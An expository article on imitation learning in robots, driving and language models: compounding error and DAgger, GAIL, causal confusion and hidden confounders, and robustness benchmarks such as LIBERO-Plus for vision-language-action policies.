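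A language model depends heavily on its own output. After 500 words of an answer, nearly everything it reads besides the question is text it wrote. If its training examples contain only correct solutions, it may never have seen how to continue well after a mistake in the third line. On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to this problem by training the student model to match a stronger teacher's probabilities on answers the student wrote.

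The student usually trains on fresh answers each time instead of on a growing collection. A common measure of the mismatch at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student's probabilities q to the teacher's probabilities p:

Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

where the sum runs over all possible tokens y. One way to reduce it is to grade each token that the student wrote by log p − log q. If the student gave a token a probability of 60 per cent and the teacher gives it only 1 per cent, the grade is about −4.1. If the teacher gives it 90 per cent, the grade is about 0.4. A token that leads the answer astray can therefore get a much worse grade than the sensible tokens around it, whereas a reward for the final answer would not show where the mistake was.

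Several of DAgger's difficulties disappear here. A bad answer during training harms nobody, and the teacher can label thousands of tokens without getting tired. The teacher also gives a probability for every possible token, which contains more information than a single steering angle. This helps explain why the method needed only a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning in Alibaba's comparison for Qwen3.

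But the developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which many companies don't provide for their models, and the comparison is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. The teacher may also be a poor guide to the student's mistakes. It learned much of its behaviour by predicting how texts continue, and a solution that begins with an error often continues with that error. The teacher might therefore give a high probability to a wrong next line that is consistent with the error, whereas a human driver who takes over a drifting car knows to steer back into the lane.

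### When asking the expert brings no gain

The success on Star Track seems to conflict with the finding by Foster and colleagues that cloning with log loss can match interactive methods. They prove that if the policy class contains the expert and the policy uses the same parameters at every step, no interactive method can in general improve on their bound for cloning. This holds even in tasks where one mistake sets the learner back by at most one step.

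Suppose the road is icy on one morning in 1,000, and the policy class contains two policies that differ only in how they steer on ice. There is about a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 recorded drives include no ice, in which case the learner can't tell which policy is the expert's. Asking the expert during the learner's own drives doesn't help, because ice depends on the weather rather than on the learner's mistakes, so the learner meets it no more often than the expert does.

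The result doesn't apply to Star Track, though. A linear formula with a 25-by-19-pixel image almost certainly can't represent everything a human player does, so the policy class was misspecified. When the learner is bound to make some mistakes, it helps to learn what to do after them. Foster and colleagues identify several other cases in which interaction helps:

- If the policy has separate parameters for each step, DAgger's bound can grow more slowly with the horizon than cloning's.
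- In a two-step task, the expert's first action may be very hard to predict while the right correction at the second step is simple. Cloning needs many demonstrations to copy the first action. DAgger can get it wrong and learn the correction from a few runs.
- The expert may be able to say how much worse each action would be, not just which one is best. The learner can then ignore differences that don't matter. Foster and colleagues show that in some tasks this information is useful only if the learner can ask about its own situations.
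- The learner may be able to seek out a situation that the expert never visits but in which the expert's answer would settle what kind of expert it is. DAgger doesn't do this, because it doesn't deliberately explore.

An example of the last of these is a car that could drive to a patch of ice on a test track and ask the driver how to steer. One visit would replace 1,000 ordinary mornings of driving. Foster and colleagues admit that some of their examples are contrived, and they expect the practical benefits of interaction to depend on the task. Their result weakens the case for paying an expert to label rollouts solely to address compounding error, particularly when a large network can copy the expert closely.

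### Practising without the expert

A learner that can't ask the expert may still be able to practise, and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) gives it a way to tell whether its practice is going well. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) treats GAIL as one of the three foundational methods of imitation, alongside cloning and DAgger.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) trains two networks. One is the policy. The other is a *discriminator*, which receives a situation and an action and estimates whether they came from the learner or the expert. Training alternates between them:

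1. The policy performs some rollouts.
2. The program trains the discriminator to tell the learner's situations and actions from those in the demonstrations.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to reduce a cost that is lower where its behaviour looks more like the expert's.

The cost is log D(s, a), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the learner produced the pair. An ideal discriminator compares how often the learner and the expert produce each pair, which gives the following costs:

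| Who produces the situation and action more often? | D | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the learner | 1 | 0 |
| The learner, three times as often | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Both equally | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| The expert, three times as often | 0.25 | −1.39 |

When the car is on the gravel, where the expert never went, every action has a cost of 0, so the discriminator doesn't directly indicate which way to steer. But reinforcement learning also takes later costs into account. Steering left brings the car back to the lane, where costs are lower, while steering right leads further into the field. The policy can therefore learn to return to the road even though nobody has demonstrated it. Cloning has no such signal, because its loss contains no term for where an action leads.

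The frequency with which a policy produces each situation and action is its *occupancy measure*, written ρ. GAIL's objective is to minimise

D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π)

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures are equal. H is the policy's entropy, and a larger λ favours more random behaviour. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) sets out the equivalence between this and inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. GAIL does both together and produces a policy directly.

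The method can also work without recorded actions, such as from videos. *Learning from Observation* (2025) reviews versions that match the changes from one situation to the next. These assume that the learner can make the same changes as the expert, which may not hold if a robot arm is copying a human hand. Matching only the situations, without their order, isn't enough in general, because a car that drove the same road in reverse would pass through the same positions.

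GAIL saves the expert's time but brings back many of the practical difficulties of reinforcement learning. The policy must perform new rollouts as it learns, and the early ones will be poor. Driving into a field hundreds of times is acceptable only in a simulator, and if the simulator models gravel incorrectly, the policy will learn the wrong recovery. The learner must also find its way back to the road at least occasionally before it can learn to do so reliably. If the expert's recordings all come from sunny days, a discriminator may penalize anything the learner does in the rain.

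Practice can improve the theoretical guarantees. Foster and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the loss can grow more slowly with the length of the task when the learner knows how the environment responds, or can experiment in it, even if the learner can't ask the expert anything.

### Training a policy to return to what it knows

A designer who knows how the robot responds to its controls can sometimes encourage recovery without new data or practice. Mehta and colleagues add a term to the cloning loss that penalises policies that would make small deviations grow.

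Suppose a car's sideways speed equals the policy's action, and let k be the change in that action for each metre the car is off course. The deviation e then changes at the rate

de/dt = k × e

The deviation doubles about every seven seconds if k is 0.1 per second and halves about every 1.4 seconds if k is −0.5 per second. The penalty is proportional to k when k is positive and zero otherwise, so training favours policies that steer back towards the demonstrations. With several coordinates, a matrix replaces k, and the penalty applies to the real parts of its eigenvalues, which determine whether small deviations grow or shrink.

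Simchowitz and colleagues prove that there are tasks at which every simple imitator fails. Their proof doesn't rule out Mehta and colleagues' approach, which gives the learner an accurate model of the robot.

The robot may not have such a model for the rest of the world. In an air hockey test, it had a model of how its arm would move but not of where the puck would go after a collision. For this case, Mehta and colleagues add a second penalty on how strongly the policy reacts to changes in the environment. Stability conflicts with copying the expert, because a policy that ignored the puck would be perfectly stable and never hit it. The designer has to choose weights that balance the two.

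Ten people each practised for two minutes and then controlled the arm for about two and a half minutes. Mehta and colleagues trained separate policies on 15, 60 and 120 seconds of each person's data and counted how many times in a row each policy returned the puck, up to 25. With all three amounts of data, policies trained with the stability penalties made significantly more successful hits than those trained by ordinary cloning. This difference in hits disappeared when they combined everyone's data into 20 minutes of demonstrations, although the penalised policies still moved more smoothly.

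In a simulation of a drone flying between obstacles, the method reached its best success rate with fewer demonstrations than DART, and it didn't require anyone to disturb the expert. But the mathematics describes only small deviations from the demonstrations. A drone that has drifted behind an obstacle may need to fly around it, because heading straight back to the demonstrated path would crash it.

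The team also tested a simulated car at an intersection where the other driver, who had given way in the demonstrations, now ignored the car. Learners trained with the stability penalties again performed better than those trained by ordinary cloning. In this test, unfamiliar situations came from the other driver's changed behaviour as well as the learner's own mistakes. Returning to demonstrated behaviour then helps only if it still suits how the other driver now acts.

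## Why does imitation fail in unfamiliar environments?

Even a perfect copy of a driver can fail on a new road, because the situations a car meets depend on where it is as well as on who is steering. Either can change after training:

| | Expert in control | Learner in control |
|---|---|---|
| Training roads | The demonstrations | Policy-induced shift |
| New roads | Environment shift | Both shifts |

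DAgger collects corrections for the learner's mistakes on the roads where it practises, so even a thousand corrections on a dry motorway may not help on a snow-covered lane. A new environment can also change the correct action for a familiar image. Drivers on an unmarked lane keep left in Britain and right in France, so a policy cloned in Britain could steer into oncoming traffic in France while copying its demonstrations perfectly.

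Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect of a new environment in CARLA, a driving simulator with two small towns. A program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian supplied ten hours of demonstrations in one town. For a fifth of the time, software disturbed the program's steering, so the recordings also showed how to correct a drift. The cloned policy then completed these shares of its routes without a serious collision:

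| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

Corrections recorded in the first town did not prevent the drop in the second. The size of the drop is hard to predict from how much has changed. On empty streets in the new town, the policy completed 66 per cent of routes in the old weather, but more when the weather was also new.

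Robots can fail after much smaller changes. In *VLS*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe policies that can place an object in the middle of a table but hesitate, collide or miss near its edge. They argue that the robot has the necessary motor skill, but that training has tied it to particular layouts. As evidence, they improved such policies without retraining them. A vision-language model wrote a function that scored how well a proposed movement suited the new scene, and software used the score to adjust the movement while the policy generated it. On one set of altered tasks, success rates rose by up to 13 per cent. In some of the failures, therefore, the policy could already produce a suitable movement but did not select it, though the gain is too small to show that this was true of most of them.

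### Many rules fit the same recordings

Suppose every training road has a white line along its right edge and grass beyond it. A policy that steers by the line and one that steers by the grass choose the same wheel angle in every training image, so they have the same loss. They differ only on roads that have the line or the grass but not both, and the recordings include no such roads.

The number of rules that fit can be enormous. Suppose a policy receives n yes-or-no facts about the road and decides whether to brake. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of facts, and if the demonstrations cover m of them, the number of rules that fit every demonstration perfectly is

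2^(2ⁿ − m)

Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations. Even if the demonstrations cover 1,000 of them, the other 24 leave 2²⁴ rules, about 16.8 million, that fit the demonstrations. The guarantee that Foster and colleagues prove for cloning limits how often the policy departs from the expert on roads like those in the demonstrations. All these rules agree on such roads, so the guarantee does not determine which one the learner gets.

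The choice then depends on the design of the network and on chance in training, such as the random weights it starts with. Codevilla and colleagues trained two policies on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. In dense traffic in the new town, one policy tended to run into the back of other cars, while the other crashed less but often stopped for no reason and ran out of time. Over 12 training runs, the success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42 per cent. Starting from a network pretrained on photographs made results on empty streets much more consistent but barely helped in dense traffic.

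More data narrows the choice only if it covers new combinations. Codevilla and colleagues compared policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving in the same town, and ten hours gave the best results in most conditions. Their figures for red lights show how extra data can help in one town and hurt in another:

| Training data | Red lights run in training town | Red lights run in new town and weather |
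|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 47% | 64% |
| 100 hours | 27% | 78% |

The policies also reacted better to cars whose model and colour were common in the recordings.

Pooling data from many sources doesn't automatically solve this. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes misleading correlations in large robot datasets to too little variety within each sub-dataset and large differences between them. Suppose one laboratory always records cups on a wooden table and another always records drawers in a white kitchen. A policy can then infer the task from the background and ignore the instruction. *CofactVLA* (2026) describes this failure in vision-language-action models, where a familiar layout can override the instruction. Its remedy compares the model's behaviour with and without the instruction to isolate the instruction's effect.

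### Repeating the last action

A policy's inputs sometimes include its own previous action. Suppose a car records ten frames a second, and in 98 per cent of them the brake is in the same state as in the previous frame. A policy that repeats the previous action regardless of the road will predict 98 per cent of frames correctly. A policy that brakes in response to red lights and pedestrians might score only 95 per cent, because drivers release the brake at slightly different moments.

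The policy that ignores the road has the lowest classification error, but in a rollout it never moves off once it has stopped. The 20 frames it gets wrong are the only ones in which the driver started or stopped braking. Choosing actions at random with the right probabilities doesn't help much. If the driver brakes half the time, a policy whose only input is its last action learns a 2 per cent chance of switching in each frame. After stopping, it would move off in five seconds on average, whatever the colour of the light.

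Imitation can fail in unfamiliar environments because of *causal confusion*, a policy's reliance on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example, a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driving well but is useless on the road, where the light comes on only when the car is already braking. If the designer covers the dashboard, the policy has to learn to brake for the pedestrian ahead, and it drives better even though it has less information.

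To test this, the team gave learners their previous action as an extra input in five simple simulated tasks. In three Atari games, the action appeared as a small digit on the screen. All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. But those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra digit had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but got less reward.

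The paper also reproduces results by Wang and colleagues, who cloned driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's recent path:

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The path made the driver's actions easier to predict, presumably because it shows what the driver has just been doing, but it made the policy drive worse. A designer who chose between the two policies by prediction error would choose the worse one.

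As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out by experiment which inputs matter. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it can act on any subset. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, too many to test, so they try a few dozen in the environment, record the total reward from each run, and estimate how much each input helps or hurts. They then keep only the helpful inputs. Alternatively, they can ask the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differ most between subsets.

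In a simulated hopping task, this method took tens of runs, while GAIL needed about 1,500 to do as well. But the method requires rewards or an available expert, so recordings alone are not enough. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games. The method also did worse when each input mixed a real cause with a distraction, and the team tested it only in simple, artificial settings.

Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. The learner observes both the traffic light and its previous action, so nothing relevant is hidden from it. With unlimited demonstrations of every combination of the two, cloning would learn that the correct action depends on the light. They attribute the failure to limited data or a limited policy class, made worse by the loop in which a mistaken action becomes the next input. The braking example supports them in one respect, because 2 per cent of the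 recorded frames do contain the right answer. But another hour of ordinary driving would have the same proportion, so recording more may be a slow fix.

### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla and colleagues found a similar failure in their simulated towns. Their policy received the car's speed along with the camera image. A car stopped at a red light is nearly always still stopped in the next frame, so a speed of zero predicts that the driver won't accelerate. The cloned car would stop and not start again, which the team called the *inertia problem*.

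Cars failed to restart more often when the network had more training data. On empty streets in the new town and weather, raising the training data from 10 to 100 hours reduced the share of completed routes from 91 to 55 per cent, while the share that ran out of time rose from 4 to 42 per cent. The team partly fixed this by training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image, so that it had to use visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. This raised the success rate from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but some cars still failed to restart.

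Later work has reduced the problem further. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) adds a stage that first predicts whether the car should stop or go. This prevented most of these failures, though some cars still got stuck at traffic lights when there was no other moving traffic to set them moving again. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes two ways to limit what a policy learns from the past. One hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples, and the other penalises the policy for relying on leaked information about past actions.

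Some newer policies have the opposite problem and depend too little on their past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how well a small network could predict each action in a rollout from the one before. Actions from policies trained by ordinary regression were more predictable than the expert's, a sign that these policies were copying their own past actions. Actions from diffusion policies were roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert's, even though these policies received a long history.

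Ignoring the past also hurts performance on some tasks. A robot that must put a part on a peg and remove it twice before leaving it there has to track how many times it has done so. Torne and colleagues trained policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones, and reached 80 per cent success on tasks of this kind where existing methods failed entirely. Hiding history therefore does not always fix causal confusion, because it can remove a cause of the expert's action along with the distractions.

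Misleading visual cues also remain a problem. *What Matters, When?* (2026) cites evidence that ACT, a policy that predicts chunks of actions, can rely on correlations with irrelevant objects in the scene. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to discourage a policy from relying on the wrong parts of an image.

### When the expert knows more than the learner

Some failures would remain even with unlimited recordings. Suppose a driver checks the mirror before changing lanes, but the learner has only a forward-facing camera. The next lane is clear half the time, and the driver moves over whenever it is. The learner sees the same image followed by a lane change in half of the recordings, so it changes lanes at random half the time. Once the car has begun to move across, the images match those recorded after the driver had checked the mirror, when the driver nearly always finished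 the manoeuvre. The learner therefore continues, although there is still only a 50 per cent chance that the lane is clear.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) connects this with the dashboard light. The hazard makes the driver brake and also causes the light to come on, so one can model it as a hidden common cause of both. In the lane-change example, the cause really is missing from the learner's observations. Spencer and colleagues accept that in such cases cloning performs poorly even with infinite data.

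*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, when the real chance is one half, because it treats its own choice as if an informed expert had made it.

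The same mistake can persist after the learner sees results. Ortega and colleagues use five slot machines, the best of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best and chooses it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. Let θ be the best machine, a the machine chosen and o the outcome. For an expert's choice, the probability that θ is best is proportional to

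P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is the evidence that the expert's choice provides. When the learner chooses without knowing θ, its choice provides no evidence and the factor should disappear. After one play, the two calculations give these probabilities that the chosen machine is the best:

| What has happened | Own choice counted as evidence | Only the outcome counted |
|---|---|---|
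| Chosen, outcome unknown | 60% | 20% |
| Paid out | 82% | 43% |
| Did not pay out | 33% | 8% |

If the learner counts its own choice as evidence, a machine that has just failed to pay out looks more promising than it did before the learner tried it, when the probability was 20 per cent. The learner settled on the wrong machine in two of the three 20-play runs that used this calculation. In three runs that counted only the outcomes, it was choosing the best machine most of the time by the end. A few short runs can't show how common the failure is in practice, but the calculation explains why it happens.

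More recordings of the expert don't solve the problem, because the expert's choices reflect the hidden knowledge in every recording. Asking the expert about the learner's own choices can help. In the lane-change example, an expert who can see the mirror would sometimes tell the learner to go back after it had begun to move over. These corrections would teach the learner that having started a lane change doesn't mean the lane is clear. This resembles DAgger, but Ortega and colleagues point out that the reason for asking the expert is different. DAgger becomes less useful as the learner copies the expert more accurately, whereas here the learner needs the expert's answers however accurate it is.

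A rear-facing camera would be a simpler solution. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible if the observations contain nearly everything the expert used.

### Confident guesses in language models

The people who write a language model's training text often know things that the preceding words don't reveal. Suppose thousands of biographies give their subjects' birthdays, and the biographers looked up every date. If a model can't predict a particular person's birthday, it minimises log loss by spreading its probability over the possible dates. But it also learns to give a date, because the biographies almost never say "date unknown". If it assigns equal probability to all 365 dates, it will state one as confidently as the biographers did, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

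After guessing that a person's birthday is 3 March, a language model may add that the person is a Pisces, treating its own guess as evidence. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model should not treat its own words as evidence in the way it treats a person's. They illustrate the problem with an invented conversation in which a restaurant's chatbot says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. When the customer corrects it, the chatbot agrees that the menu has tacos, but it says cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks.

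People often call such invented answers *confabulations* or *hallucinations*. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "delusions" for false answers that a model gives with high certainty. It notes that delusions in reinforcement learning typically arise in unfamiliar situations, while those of language models mainly concern ordinary facts. The birthday example fits this description, because the question resembles thousands of others and the model lacks only the answer.

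Developers can train a model on examples where the answer is "I don't know", but these examples have to use questions the model can't answer, even if the writer can. If a writer answers "I don't know" to a question the model could answer correctly, the example trains the model to withhold that answer. A search tool can supply information the model lacks.

### Why a cloned policy gives no warning

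A cloned policy outputs an action for any input of the right size, including a photograph of a cow or random dots. None of ALVINN's 30 steering units indicated that an image was unfamiliar. The policy's probabilities do not reliably indicate this either. A network usually turns a score z for each action into a probability by dividing e^z by the sum of e^z over all the actions. If "left" scores 2 and "right" scores 0, the probability of "left" is 88 per cent. If an unfamiliar image happens to double the scores, that probability rises to 98 per cent.

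A designer can add a separate detector that compares new inputs with the training data, or use disagreement between several policies as an alarm, as EnsembleDAgger does. The car could then slow down, hand control to a person or ask for a demonstration. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, use detection to decide when a robot should resume learning. They argue that no set of demonstrations can cover everything a robot will meet, but that constant updating could harm what it has already learned.

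Their robot therefore learns from its own experience only after it detects a shift. A discriminator estimates the probability d that an action came from an expert, and the program weights the action by d/(1 − d) as it continues cloning. An action with a d of 0.9 counts 81 times as much as one with a d of 0.1. In simulated tasks with added noise, the method adapted better than the alternatives they tested. It still depends on the discriminator recognising good actions in an unfamiliar situation, which may be hard if the new environment requires actions that no demonstrator took.

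False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of familiar images and the car processes ten images a second, it will raise one false alarm every ten seconds on average. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more real changes. Many unfamiliar inputs, such as a new roadside advertisement, are also harmless.

Some failures happen in situations that look familiar. A car waiting at a traffic light is one of the most common sights in the recordings, so a detector of unfamiliar situations would not react if the light turned green and the car stayed still. It also would not react if the car changed lanes without a view behind, because the forward-facing camera records the same image whether or not the next lane is clear.

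## How well do today's imitation-trained systems cope with unfamiliar environments?

By 2025, many vision-language-action models completed over 95 per cent of the tasks in LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for such models. The tasks are simulated tabletop ones, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test uses the same tasks, objects and instructions as the training demonstrations, and changes only the objects' starting positions, by amounts too small to notice. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model copes with unfamiliar environments, so two groups altered the benchmark to get better evidence.

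### Moving the camera, the arm and the soup

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models while changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. These are the success rates, in per cent, for five of them:

| Model | Unaltered | Camera position | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
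| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were large. They moved the camera up to twice as far from the scene, or swung it around the scene by as much as 75 degrees. A person could still do the task by watching from the new position. A policy trained with only one camera position has probably learned to match an object's place in the image to an arm movement, and that match no longer holds once the camera moves.

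A camera on the robot's wrist helps because it travels with the arm, so moving the external camera doesn't affect its picture. When the external camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7 per cent of the time with a wrist camera and 16.8 per cent without one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of attempts. The wrist camera did not help when the arm started in a different pose.

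Several models coped well when the researchers changed the object layout by adding unfamiliar objects, but did much worse when the researchers moved the object that the robot had to pick up. Zhou and colleagues measured how far they could move that object before the models failed, running 50 attempts per task. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units from its usual place, and the newer π0.5 stopped at about 0.4. On one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38 per cent of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

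Their other tests suggest why. When they removed the salad dressing, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. The bottle was in nearly the same spot in every demonstration, so a policy that replays one movement fits the demonstrations almost as well as a policy that locates the bottle.

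New wording lowered the models' success rates less, by about 25 percentage points on average. This figure overstates how well they handle new wording, because a policy that ignores its instructions is unaffected when they change. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, its success on one group of tasks hardly fell. It fell considerably on longer tasks, so the model was not ignoring language everywhere. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. Zhou and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they replaced an instruction with random letters. They also found that a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on when given separate instructions, but failed when a single instruction asked for both.

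Tests that change one thing at a time can also make a policy look more robust than it is. Let s₀ be the success rate in unaltered tasks, and s₁ and s₂ the rates under two separate changes. If each change reduced success by the same proportion whether or not the other was present, the rate under both would be

s₁₂ = s₁ × s₂ / s₀

If a moved camera and image noise affected OpenVLA-OFT independently, it would succeed about 47 per cent of the time with both (59.7 × 76.7 / 97.1). Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on this model, with 2,000 trials for each pair, and it consistently did worse than this kind of calculation predicts. This matters in a real kitchen, which differs from a training set in many ways at once.

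### Narrow data or imitation itself?

RIPT-VLA, in the last row of the table, was trained with reinforcement learning as well as demonstrations, but its scores are within three percentage points of OpenVLA-OFT's in every column. Reinforcement learning apparently gave no protection against these changes, so the benchmark results don't isolate imitation as the cause of the drop in scores. Every model in the table was adapted to a narrow set of scenes, which could explain most of the drop.

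Fei and colleagues tested this by still using imitation but training on more varied data. They used software to generate over 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, then fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. With a moved camera, it rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, close to the score on unaltered tasks. But with a changed starting pose, it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent, and another version of the same model had already reached 31.9 per cent without the extra data. The same software produced the training and test scenes, so the result doesn't show how the policy would handle kinds of change the software can't produce.

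Scores had improved a good deal by October 2026. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a *world action model*, a policy that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do. After fine-tuning on the official demonstrations, the model scored 98.2 per cent on the original LIBERO and 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus. It scored 96.2 per cent with a changed starting pose. Extra data had barely reduced this weakness a year earlier, but the new score shows that it is not a fixed limit of learning from demonstrations. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene remained unsolved.

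*RoboSeed* (2026) reports a less favourable result for ABot-M0, another recent model, which had no additional training for the altered tasks:

| Group of tasks | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 97.4% | 86.3% |
| Different objects | 100.0% | 83.4% |
| Different goals | 97.6% | 75.4% |
| Long tasks | 92.0% | 75.5% |
| All | 96.8% | 80.0% |

The first column covers 2,000 attempts and the second covers 10,030, one for each altered task. ABot-M0 failed about six times as often in the altered tasks as in the original ones, and ΔWAM nearly seven times as often. Both did better than the five models in the first table, whose overall scores on LIBERO-Plus ranged from 15.6 to 69.6 per cent. But a user who relied on the original benchmark would greatly underestimate how often these two models fail.

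Small differences between models mean little in some of these comparisons. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows a LIBERO-PRO protocol with 20 attempts per task, which gives 200 attempts per score. If the true success rate is 50 per cent, chance alone can easily move such a score by 7 percentage points in either direction. ΔWAM's 2.1-point lead over π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus is based on many more attempts, but ΔWAM's score comes from a single trained model. In the driving experiments by Codevilla and colleagues, retraining with a different random seed changed some scores by far more than 2.1 points.

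### Adding trial and error in simulation

A more direct comparison of imitation with reinforcement learning comes from Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*. They taught a real robot arm to pick up objects and put them in a bowl, starting from π0.5 each time. One policy learned from 50 demonstrations by a person controlling the arm. A second also learned from 1,000 demonstrations that software had generated in a simulator. A third began like the second and then practised in the simulator, where reinforcement learning adjusted it to reduce

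L = L_RL + β × L_SFT

The first term is low when the policy earns a lot of reward in simulation. The second is the ordinary imitation loss on the real demonstrations, weighted by β. This second term stops the policy from forgetting how real scenes look and how the real arm moves. Removing it cut success on the real robot from about 81 to 40 per cent, even though success in simulation kept rising.

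They then tested the three policies on the real arm in familiar conditions, with new kinds of object, and with the arm starting 5 centimetres away and turned by 30 degrees:

| Training | Familiar conditions | New objects | New starting poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations | 71.9% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 68.8% | 31.3% | 55.0% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 81.3% | 56.3% | 70.0% |

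The policy that learned from real demonstrations alone had no examples of other starting poses, because every demonstration began with the arm in the same position. It kept 35 per cent of its success rate with new objects, compared with about 69 per cent for the policy that practised in simulation.

These figures don't show that the reward made the difference, because reinforcement learning also gave the third policy far more experience in the simulator. The two policies trained in simulation had also seen 25 kinds of simulated object, while the first had seen only the real toys. The samples were small too, with 64 attempts in familiar conditions and only four objects and five poses in the tests of new starting poses.

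Shi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the method from that of the data in another task, opening a drawer. They trained a policy by imitation on the same 20 real demonstrations and on about 160,000 steps recorded from a policy that had already learned the task in simulation. The recordings contained roughly as much simulated experience as reinforcement learning had used. Imitation with these recordings succeeded 20 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent with the usual simulated demonstrations, while reinforcement learning reached 65 per cent. The gap was much smaller in a similar comparison on the pick-and-place task, where imitation succeeded 75.0 per cent of the time and reinforcement learning 81.3 per cent.

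This is the best evidence here that the learning method matters as well as the amount of data. But these comparisons used familiar conditions, so they don't show how much of the advantage would remain with new objects. They also don't separate the effect of reward from the effect of practice in situations the learner reaches. Training a policy with DAgger in the same simulator would help to separate the two, because DAgger also provides such practice but uses an expert's corrections instead of a reward.

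More varied images did not explain the gain. Shi and colleagues made 1,000 visually altered copies of the real demonstrations. Policies trained by imitation with these copies succeeded 67.2 per cent of the time in familiar conditions, less often than with the original recordings alone. Jijia Liu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in simulation in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025). Reinforcement learning improved how policies handled new instructions and disturbances to their movements, but made little difference to how they handled changes in appearance.

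The evidence that simulation is useful in practice is stronger than the evidence against imitation. On the drawer task, the policy that used reinforcement learning and 20 real demonstrations did at least as well as imitation with 200 demonstrations. Imitation was still necessary, because a policy that went straight to reinforcement learning never succeeded on the real robot.

### Robots in homes they have never seen

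Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 by putting mobile robots in homes that were absent from the training data and asking them to clean kitchens and bedrooms. This looks much harder than moving a bowl in a simulator. The robots could put dishes in a sink or clothes in a laundry basket, but not every time. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in around 100 homes, but most of it came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and images with text from the web.

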